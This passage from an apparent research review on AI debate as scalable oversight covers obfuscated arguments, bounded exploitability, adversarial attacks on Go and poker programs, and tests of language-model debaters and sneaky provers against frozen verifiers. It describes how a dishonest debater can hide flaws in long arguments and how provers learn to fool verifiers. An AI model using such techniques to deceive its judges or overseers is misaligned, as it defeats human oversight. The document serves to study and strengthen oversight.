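Bob has no clue where to look, so he finds the flaw with probability 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. Alice wins the other 99.9% of debates. Her bounded exploitability is about 0.001, but her exploitability against an unlimited opponent is 1.

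| Steps Bob can check | Alice's win rate | Bounded exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 1 |

A correct argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge. If Bob checks 1,000 steps, he will find them all true every time when the argument is correct and 99.9% of the time when it has one flaw. After seeing Bob find no errors, a judge who was 50% confident that the argument was flawed should become about 49.97% confident. In either case, Alice can say that her argument is probably sound, and Bob can say that it must contain a mistake he can't locate. Rules that favour Alice here let her win with a flawed argument, while rules that favour Bob let him defeat any long argument by claiming that it has a hidden flaw.

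Barnes and Christiano illustrate this symmetry with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number known to be composite but not known to have been factored. The honest debater proves that it is composite with a primality test. The dishonest one replies that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can say that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the proof about the primality test is wrong without knowing which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that a flaw in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They saw no such difference in the physics debates. An expert may find an argument suspicious only because she has solved many similar problems, and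 she can't easily turn that experience into steps that a layperson can check.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, and one had around 30 claims before it was half finished. The debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim was between near certainty and 96% confidence, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

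In the example, a developer could wrongly conclude that at most 0.1% of Alice's answers are wrong, when all of them could be. This happens if the developer puts bounded exploitability into the limit on wrong answers, p ≤ ε/Δ, with ε = 0.001 and Δ = 1. The calculation takes ε from play against a weak Bob but Δ from play against an ideal Bob. Against the weak Bob, Alice loses only 0.001 by giving a wrong answer, so Δ should also be 0.001, which makes the limit 100%.

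A red team, a group that tests a system by trying to defeat it, could therefore measure a low bounded exploitability quite accurately and still have no evidence of honesty. It could catch this Alice by testing her on many questions. If every answer rests on a million steps, one of them flawed, 3,000 debates give the red team a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. If only 1% of her answers are wrong, it needs about 300,000 debates for the same chance.

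Alice can defeat this approach with little effort, too. A debate follows a single path through the argument, so ten more rounds require only ten more choices of S from her but multiply the number of steps in the argument by 1,024. Bob's 1,000 checks then find the flaw in about one debate in a million, and Alice's bounded exploitability falls from 0.001 to 0.000001. A developer who selected debaters for low bounded exploitability would favour the one with the more obfuscated arguments.

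Some long arguments do not have this weakness. Suppose an argument's conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of its steps are false. If the conclusion is false, Bob's 1,000 checks would find a false step more than 99.99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few flaws. They think many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

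### Keeping the critic's cost close to the prover's

One reply is to change the rules so that Bob can win without locating the flaw. The aim is relative efficiency: Bob should need only modestly more computation than Alice. Written out, the condition requires that a polynomial p exists with the following property:

For every policy A, there is a policy B that makes A's wrong answers unprofitable and uses at most p(n) times as much computation as A, where n is the length of the question.

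Buhl and colleagues ask for a polynomial factor of this kind, but the structured physics debates do not meet that condition when the dishonest debater uses the recipe above. With k rounds, Alice makes k choices and Bob faces up to 2ᵏ checks, so no polynomial bounds the ratio of his checks to her choices.

Because B may depend on A, a developer who changes Alice's policy may need a new Bob. A fixed budget T also isn't enough, because the budget has to grow with Alice's computation.

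Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove a precise version for a protocol in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims. Let R be the reward that an honest Alice can secure, and let η be a small tolerance. For every policy of Alice's, some Bob of limited size holds her to

average payoff ≤ R × (share of right answers) + η.

If 60% of her answers are right and η is 0.01 × R, she earns at most 0.61 × R. Answering honestly would earn her R on nearly all questions, whatever the size of Bob's policy, as long as she can answer her own subclaims and her conclusions aren't too sensitive to them.

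Bob's policy in the theorem is a circuit that can consult Alice's policy at every gate. Up to a constant factor, its size is q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each round and d is the number of rounds. "Modestly more" holds only when q is small, because the factor q × 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims and about ten billion for ten. The tolerance η also has to be small compared with R, and reducing it tenfold makes the circuit a hundred times larger.

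The theorem limits the computation needed to run Bob's policy, but not the computation needed to find it. The proof builds the policy with a procedure that compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers at every step. Computing those answers would take exponential time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run". A suitable policy therefore exists, but training may not be able to find it within T. A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* similarly argued that debate in general relies on debaters who can find the whole tree of subclaims, which amounts to assuming that training finds the game's only equilibrium.

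Training depends on how large Bob's advantage is, as well as on whether he has one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in the older form of debate, a Bob who picks subclaims at random occasionally catches a lie. With two subclaims per round and 20 rounds, he succeeds about once in a million debates, so training almost never has a success to reinforce.

### Budgets after deployment

Bounded equilibrium is arguably the right target. Every real opponent has limited computation, and ordinary exploitability counts opponents that nobody could build. And if a protocol had a critic that took little computation to find and to run, an equilibrium between bounded players would be enough to make wrong answers unprofitable.

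Exploitability measured at one computation budget gives no upper limit on exploitability at a larger one. In the million-step example, increasing the budget a hundredfold raises bounded exploitability from 0.001 to 0.1. The debater who concedes to a 20-letter password would look nearly unbeatable at both budgets until someone obtained the password. Buhl and colleagues suggest drawing many replies from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate the gain from more computation. This can reveal a gradual rise in exploitability but can't predict a sudden jump. A better search method can have the same effect as a larger budget, so a forecast of computing power isn't enough to choose which T to test.

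It also matters whose budget grows. If critics become stronger after deployment, they expose more of Alice's lies, although perhaps only after people have acted on her answers. They may also defeat correct answers that she cannot defend. A growing budget for Alice is more serious. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that continued training during deployment could make her capable of more harmful actions. A test of the earlier Alice against a fixed T doesn't cover the later one. Under the relative efficiency condition, the developer would have to increase Bob's budget along with hers and train him again.

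The developer can limit an opponent's computation in the safety case's offline datacentre, where both players use the developer's machines. When a system is open to the public, outsiders decide how much computation to use. Cryptographers face a similar problem, and they choose keys so long that the best known attack would take far more computation than anyone could obtain. They can do so because researchers have tried for decades to break the same few ciphers. No one has spent decades attacking a newly trained debater, and every round of retraining replaces it with a different one.

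## What a search for an opponent can show: evidence from poker and Go

A developer who cannot compute Bob's best response to Alice can still search for a strong opponent and measure how much she loses to it. Researchers have done this for years with programs that play poker and Go. In some poker games they can also compute the exact best response, so they can check how far a search fell short of it.

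### What one opponent proves

Suppose a search produces an opponent B′. Alice earns at least as much against B′ as against her strongest opponent, so u(A, B′) ≥ floor(A). It follows that

exploitability of A ≥ v − u(A, B′)

If the game's value is ½ and Alice wins 30% of her games against B′, her exploitability is at least 0.2. This bound holds however B′ was found, whether through a month of training or a lucky guess.

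A failed search gives no upper bound on exploitability. Even if Alice beats a hundred opponents, the next one may beat her every time. The lower bound can also be uninformative. If Alice wins 60% of her games against the best opponent found, the bound is ½ − 0.6 = −0.1, but exploitability is never negative anyway.

The bound also requires v, which is often unknown when the debaters have different roles. In that case the developer can compare B′ with Bob, the opponent Alice trained against. No policy earns more than ceiling(B) against Bob, so u(A, B) ≤ ceiling(B), and therefore

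gap(A, B) ≥ u(A, B) − u(A, B′)

If Alice wins 62% of debates against Bob and 40% against B′, the equilibrium gap is at least 0.22, whatever v is.

### Sampling error and missed opponents

A developer has to estimate u(A, B′) from a finite number of games. Standard statistics can bound the error in that estimate, and more games tighten the bound. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. One opponent won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo, which puts its true win rate between about 94% and 97% with 95% confidence.

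An earlier opponent had lost all 1,000 of its games against KataGo with the same modification. With 95% confidence, that opponent's true win rate was below 0.3%. This estimate was precise for the earlier opponent but useless for measuring KataGo's exploitability, since another opponent could win about 96% of the time. Playing more games against the earlier opponent would not have revealed the later one.

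Testing many opponents introduces another statistical error. Suppose a developer trains twenty opponents that each have a 50% chance of winning any game against Alice, and tests each over 100 games. The luckiest will typically win about 59, so Alice will look exploitable even though none of these opponents has an advantage over her. The developer can easily correct this error by picking the opponent with the best record and measuring its win rate in a new set of games.

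To get an upper bound, the developer has to assume something about the search. Suppose it always recovers at least a share r of the true exploitability. Then

exploitability of A ≤ (measured exploitability)/r

If r = 0.9, a measured value of 0.018 would mean a true value of at most 0.02. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that Alice's play is optimal whenever a search finds no exploit. The assumption can be tested in poker.

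### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and bet fixed amounts over four rounds while up to five shared cards appear. The game has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. Once one player's policy is fixed, a program can compute the best response by working backwards from the end of every possible hand. At each point it averages over the cards and the opponent's actions and picks the responder's most profitable action.

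The usual version of this calculation visits the whole game tree, which was infeasible for a game of this size. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, developed a method that can often avoid visiting the whole tree. It works well for poker because the bets and shared cards are public and only the private cards are hidden. Before any shared cards appear, there are about 1.6 million ways to deal the two private hands, and the usual calculation treats each of them separately. The faster method goes through each public sequence of bets and cards only once. It tracks how likely the opponent is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands, and uses those probabilities to find the responder's best action for each of her own hands at the same time. Different computers can process different public sequences, and Johanson and colleagues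 describe their method as well suited to parallel machines.

Researchers could now measure the exploitability of programs they had previously judged only by match results. Polaris, which beat human professionals in 2008, turned out to lose roughly a quarter of a bet per hand to its strongest possible opponent.

Programs of that period used abstraction. They treated similar hands as identical, solved the resulting smaller game and applied its solution to real poker. An optimal strategy for the smaller game can be exploitable in the full game, because opponents can use distinctions that the smaller game ignores. In toy games, grouping hands more finely had sometimes produced a more exploitable strategy. Johanson and colleagues could examine for the first time how abstraction affects worst-case play outside toy games.

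Four years later, an exact best response served as a certificate. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, used a new algorithm, CFR+, to compute a strategy for the full game. The best response to it wins less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand) per hand. Someone who played that best response for a lifetime could not show with statistical confidence that the strategy was imperfect, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". The certificate doesn't depend on CFR+ having worked as intended, because the best response is calculated from the finished strategy alone. It also bounds the game's value tightly enough to prove that the dealer has a substantial advantage.

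A developer would want this kind of evidence for a debater, but the method that produced it would not help much in a debate. The method saves work by grouping hidden cards, and debaters have no hidden cards. A debate is hard to search because debaters can send so many different public messages, each of which leads to a separate branch of the tree.

### Local best response in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points to about 10¹⁶⁰. An exact best response is infeasible to compute, so Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling devised a substitute that needs less computation, called local best response. As Timbers and colleagues describe it, the method uses the opponent's known policy to work out how likely the opponent is to hold each private hand, and then looks a short way ahead. It estimates the value of the rest of the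 hand with a rule of thumb, usually by assuming that both players will check or call from then on.

The results for Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, depended heavily on how the researchers set up the search. Amounts are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, because the forced bets of half a big blind and one big blind average 0.75 big blinds.

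| Search method | Actions it could consider | Winnings against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Fold or call | 522 |
| Local best response | 56 bet sizes | 763 |
| Local best response, only checking or calling in the first two rounds | 56 bet sizes | 3,763 |
| Local best response, only checking or calling in the first two rounds | Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | 4,020 |
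| Learned best response (Timbers and colleagues) | Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | 1,259 |

In the largest result, Slumbot lost more than five times as much per hand as a player who always folds. Match results against ordinary opponents would not have suggested this, since a program that lost this heavily to them would not be considered strong.

The two rows with 56 bet sizes also show how much a search can miss. The unrestricted search had every option the restricted one had, so a true best response would have won at least as much without the restriction. Yet the restricted search won about five times as much. The unrestricted search therefore missed at least 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, probably because the rule of thumb misjudges positions early in the hand. A tester who tried only the unrestricted search would have reported 763, which is a correct lower bound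 on exploitability but far too low as an estimate of it.

Against another fixed policy, the opponent meant to exploit it lost heavily, with a result of −867. Changing only the set of bets raised the result to 46.

### Learning a best response

Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need a rule of thumb for each game. When Alice's policy is fixed, her opponent faces an ordinary learning problem in which she is part of the environment, and the optimal solution to that problem is a best response. Their algorithm trains a neural network that suggests moves and predicts payoffs. Before each move, it runs many simulations:

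1. It draws Alice's hidden information, such as her cards, from the exact probabilities implied by her policy and her actions so far.
2. It plays the game forward from there. On its own turns, it favours moves that look profitable or that it has rarely tried.
3. On Alice's turns, it asks her policy what she would do.
4. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's prediction as the estimated payoff and updates the values of the moves that led there.

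After each game, the trainers adjust the network so that its predictions match the result and its suggestions match the moves the simulations favoured. If querying Alice's policy is too slow, they can use an approximation of it instead. This may produce a weaker opponent, but the lower bound remains valid because the final test uses the real Alice.

The first tests of the method used cases where the exact answer was known. In small games, it recovered 95% to 99% of the exact equilibrium gap against policies that move at random, and 94.9% to 99.9% against partly optimised policies in bidding and pursuit games. In limit hold'em, it recovered 90% against random play, while local best response recovered about 65%. Its lowest result was 77%, against a no-limit player who always raises. That figure may be an underestimate because the comparison used an upper bound on the exact value.

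These figures, measured on badly flawed policies, might suggest an r of about 0.9. Timbers and colleagues warn that when exploitability is close to zero, small absolute errors become large percentage errors. The same share may therefore not hold for the nearly optimal policies a developer would want to certify.

The Slumbot result is stronger evidence against the assumption. The learned opponent won 1,259, less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response had won with its best settings. The comparison is imperfect because the learned opponent played a reconstruction of Slumbot, with a configuration that Slumbot's author thought matched the original. If the reconstruction shares the original's weaknesses, the method found at most 31% of the exploitability of a strong program in a large game, compared with at least 95% of the gap in most small games.

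Timbers and colleagues also trained opponents against two Go programs built with the AlphaZero method, in which a program learns by playing itself. The programs differed only in how they learned to evaluate positions. The stronger program won about 77% of the games between them, but it lost about 40% of its games against the opponent trained to beat it, while the weaker program lost only about 20% against its own trained opponent. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker program is less exploitable, but that doesn't follow from these results. If the players draw lots for colours, Go's value is ½, so win rates of 40% and 20% both give lower bounds on exploitability that are below zero. The trained opponents may have been too weak to reveal how exploitable either program was.

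A change in the training schedule supports this reading. The opponent first played against a version that ran one simulation per move, and the number was then raised in stages to the full 800. Timbers and colleagues report that the estimate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues report the same results in more detail, with a 90% win rate against the program without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations. The programs had not changed, and a tester who stopped before trying the new schedule would have had no evidence that anything could beat them more than half the time.

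The training record can also show how hard a player is to beat, which exploitability doesn't measure. In a small poker game, always folding and a partly optimised strategy had almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the learned opponent took much longer to exploit the partly optimised strategy.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Its strength depends on the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. Without search it is competitive with top professionals, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

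Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network against it, starting from random weights. They called this victim-play, as opposed to self-play. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict the replies, whereas a normal Go program assumes the opponent will play as it would itself. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. Because the untrained attacker would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, the researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions from KataGo's published training history, then against stronger versions, and finally against versions that searched before moving.

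The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

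Repeating the attack against the modified program produced a very different opponent, which induces KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often its estimate doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. This opponent won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of games against the original KataGo using 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

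More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. At ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 36 of 50 games (72%). With so few games, the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 84%, but that whole range is above one half.

The attacker is not a good Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo was vulnerable even though researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer in games like Go as players improve, and even though idealised versions of self-play provably converge to equilibrium.

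People could also exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. The attacking program, without further training, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

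Players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited these weaknesses. Many skilled people had thus used it for years without finding a strategy that an expert could learn from game records.

### New defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version of KataGo at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings. The extra training took about half as much computation as the original attack.

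In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest and tried two other defences. They counted a program as robust if it avoided game-losing blunders that a human would not make and if training an opponent to beat it took a great deal of computation. The table compares how defended programs did against an existing attacker and against one trained specifically to beat them, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets where the papers give them.

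| Defended program | Existing attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo barred from passing early | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% (256) | 81% (512) |
| Go program with a different kind of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The December 2023 version of KataGo had received more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May version, but a new ring attacker still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Another attacker exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, and its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's. KataGo's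 training had included that rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

The developers added both new attacks to KataGo's training. Another ring attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

In each round of the nine-round defence, the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new defender. About 18% of the defender's games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play. With enough search, each defender could beat all earlier attackers. The final attacker, whose training used 26% as much computation as the final defender's, still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker that had never seen the intermediate defenders won 81% of games when the defender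 searched 512 positions per move, and its training used less than 5% as much computation as the defender's.

In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against the defender it had trained to beat. But the final attacker also beat those three defenders, even when the defenders searched many positions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders were no more robust than the last one, and that the attackers in those rounds had got stuck during training. A tester who looked only at one of those rounds might have thought the defence had worked.

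The remaining defence replaced the convolutional network used in most strong Go programs with a transformer. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might stop them from recognising large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers estimated that their transformer program played at the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games, and the original attacker won 2.5% without any adjustment. Since the kind of network was not the cause of the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that only meets an equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way may have little reason to explore and may settle at a local equilibrium.

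The defences gave some protection. The separate attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stopped. The original attacker had quickly gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at that level. The final defender's bounded exploitability was therefore probably lower than the original program's at the same attack budget. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and they think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might work. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in the nine-round experiment.

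Some training methods include this search from the start. Martin and Sandholm train policies to reduce their measured exploitability while other networks learn to increase it. In one version, several candidate opponents compete, and the strongest get the most training. The weaker ones also get some, because otherwise one candidate could dominate and the rest would never improve. This method outperformed earlier ones on games with continuous choices. However, it minimises a lower bound on exploitability, which can fall either because the policies have improved or because they have changed in ways that stop the candidates from finding their weaknesses.

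In all these experiments, a program's strength against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Success against one attacker did not predict success against the next, either. The evidence comes mostly from one family of Go programs and a few attack methods, so it doesn't establish how often a strong, tested program has an exploit that is easy to find. But it does show that strength and a record of surviving attacks are not sufficient evidence that no such exploit exists.

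### From board games to debate

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy case for a defender. The programs are far better than people, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and the game is adversarial, so playing well and resisting attack should not conflict. The programs also had a weakness that people could understand and teach novices to avoid. Debaters have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all. If an attacker can send any of 10³⁰¹ messages, an exploit could go unnoticed among far more options than in Go.

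Debate also has a judge who can be wrong, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner exactly. An opponent might beat Alice by exploiting the judge's bias toward long objections, as Bob did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues. The opponent's win rate would still be a valid lower bound on Alice's exploitability, because the judge is part of the game, but it would show less about Alice's play than the captured rings show about KataGo's.

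Language models may have fewer such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo and its rivals learned mainly from their own games and may rarely have seen a large ring under attack. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many bad arguments and replies to them. Training methods that use a varied population of opponents, or that aim directly at equilibrium, might also do better than plain self-play. One such method has produced a strong player of Stratego, a game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. Neither study of KataGo tested these methods.

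A debater's weaknesses may also be harder to find. A Go attacker can play a huge number of games because a computer can score each one with very little computation. If the judge is a person, nobody can run that many debates, so the attacker has to train against a model of the judge, and an exploit that works on the model may fail on the person. An attack that uses 14% of its target's training computation is also affordable for KataGo but would be very expensive for one of the largest language models, even though the attacker could start from an existing model instead of random weights. Most tests of a debater will therefore use a smaller share of its training computation than the attacks on KataGo did, so a failure to find an exploit will be weaker evidence that none exists.

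Retraining also makes old tests less useful. An attacker that beat the finished KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. An attacker trained against the early version did not do well against later ones. Wang and colleagues infer that different versions have their own weaknesses. A debater that keeps training during deployment, as in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, could therefore lose the weaknesses that testers found and acquire others that nobody has looked for.

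## Adversarial tests of language-model debaters and provers

The attacks on KataGo have a direct counterpart in debate, in which researchers freeze Alice, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls. Buhl and colleagues list this test among the possible checks for their safety case. Several experiments contain parts of it, but none of those described below runs all of it on a debater that has itself trained in debate, and none estimates how much such a debater would lose to a best response.

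### Freezing one debater and training the other

The test takes four steps:

1. Save a copy of Alice's network and stop updating it. If one network plays both roles, Bob needs a separate copy, because training him would otherwise change Alice too.
2. Measure Alice's win rate against the present Bob on questions that neither has trained on.
3. Train Bob against the frozen Alice under the original rules, with the original judge, and reward him for winning.
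4. Choose the most successful version of Bob, and measure Alice's win rate against him on a fresh set of questions.

Suppose her win rate falls from 60% to 45%. Bob's old policy was then at least 15 percentage points short of a best response, so the two policies did not form an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.15. Both win rates are estimates, and to measure the fall to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the developer needs up to about 4,800 debates before the extra training and as many after it. A model can judge that many, but a panel of people would struggle to. A fall doesn't show that Alice's answers are wrong, since Bob may have learned to beat correct ones.

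The test measures only one of the two gains that make up the equilibrium gap. To measure the other, the developer freezes the old Bob and trains Alice. If her win rate against him rises from 60% to 70%, the gap is at least 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Buhl and colleagues would count a steady reward in the first test as evidence that Alice had not been avoiding good strategies. This evidence is indirect, because even if no Bob can lower Alice's win rate below 60%, she may be passing up a strategy that would beat the old Bob more often.

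### What a steady reward is worth

If Alice's win rate stays at 60%, the lower bound on Bob's possible gain is zero, which was already known. The more thorough the search was, the more reassurance the developer can take from the unchanged win rate.

If Bob fails to lower Alice's reward after a few hundred training steps, that is much weaker evidence that she is hard to exploit than if he fails after a few hundred thousand. The developer should therefore report her reward throughout Bob's training, along with the computation he had used at each point. If her reward is still falling when training stops, the final figure understates how much Bob could lower it with a slightly larger budget.

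If Bob starts from his current weights, he is already a competent critic, but he keeps the habits that led him to his current strategy. Starting from an earlier version or from another developer's model costs more and may lead him to different replies. Using several starts also protects against a single run getting stuck, as attackers did in three of the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo.

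The choice of questions affects which weaknesses Bob is likely to find. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of their mathematics problems and tested on the other half. The network's reward was much higher on the training half when it was based on the answer key, but the difference was much smaller when it was based on a judge's verdicts. One explanation they offer is that a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, a Bob who trains on thousands of questions will learn an objection that always sways this judge more easily than he will learn to find the particular mistake in each of Alice's arguments. Her reward could then fall steeply without revealing anything about those mistakes.

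The judge in the test should be the one the developer will rely on. If people will judge the real debates, testing with a model judge can mislead, because the two can react differently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate made human judges more accurate. Among model judges with no planted belief, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a Bob who trains against one judge would probably make the differences between judges larger.

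The rules also have to stay the same. If the developer lifted a word limit on Bob's criticism for the test, Bob might win nearly every debate, as he did in the early runs by Kenton and colleagues, but he would be winning a different game from the one Alice had learned.

### Sneaky provers against frozen verifiers

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI built this kind of attack into the training of a prover-verifier game. In each of several rounds, they first trained a new verifier on solutions from an initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Half of these solutions were correct. They then froze the verifier and trained a prover against it, starting from the prover's original weights, in both the helpful and the sneaky role. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Only the verifier's mixture of training solutions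 changed between rounds.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to reach that point. This might have been a side effect of sharing one network with the helpful prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers. Two of their three reward schemes rewarded convincing wrong solutions, and the third rewarded any convincing solution, right or wrong. Each attack ran for up to 8,000 steps.

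The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. Two of the three attacks could exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pre-training computation until round 4, counting from round 0. A verifier with a hundredth could be exploited only in round 0.

The number of steps to an exploit estimates how large an attacker's budget must be before the verifier fails by a set amount. This shows how hard the verifier is to beat, but it does not measure exploitability. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks were far from complete and that they had no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover of the same kind.

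The improvement over the rounds also depended on how Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover during the main training. Under one alternative scheme, a solution earned a fixed penalty whenever its correctness didn't match the prover's role, however convincing it was. The sneaky prover then succeeded faster in round 3 than in round 1, and began to take longer again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. A verifier trained this way can look robust against familiar opponents but fail against one that writes differently.

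The attacks that still worked became harder for people to spot. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, grew more accurate over the rounds on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single subtle one, such as translating the problem's words into the wrong equation.

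Other researchers have continued this line of work, for example with the 2026 decoupled prover-verifier game. Li and colleagues classify both Hammond and Adam-Day's 2025 work and the original prover-verifier game as attempts to check an AI system's output through an interactive proof with a single prover.

All the attacks by Kirchner and colleagues require known correct answers, at least to count how many of the convincing solutions are wrong. A developer could run the frozen-debater test even on questions whose answers nobody knows, because it requires only a judge.

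### Training debaters on mathematics

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success in making judges more accurate by training models to debate. Earlier training of debaters had brought no significant gain in accuracy. The debaters argued over questions about stories, each with two possible answers, and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges can become more accurate even if each debater remains easy to beat, so judge accuracy is little evidence of how exploitable the debaters are.

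Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in August 2026 whether a critic, Bob, could stop the answering debater, Alice, from learning to fool the judge. Both debaters started from a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed during training. On problems similar to those in a selective American school competition, the judge could solve about two thirds by itself, and the debaters initially solved slightly fewer. After reading Alice's solution and Bob's criticism, the judge gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

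| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

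They consider it more important that debate kept accuracy near its peak. The judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer with Bob than without. Without Bob, they agreed less and less with the truth, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

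Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as before. They call this a relatively mild test, because instructions are easier to unlearn than a disposition trained into the weights.

The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. All the problems had answers that a program could check, and a solution with the right final answer counted as correct even if its reasoning was flawed. The debaters and the judge came from the same family of models, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of people and advanced AI systems would be. Training needed a word limit on Bob to stay balanced, and it took more steps than training without him.

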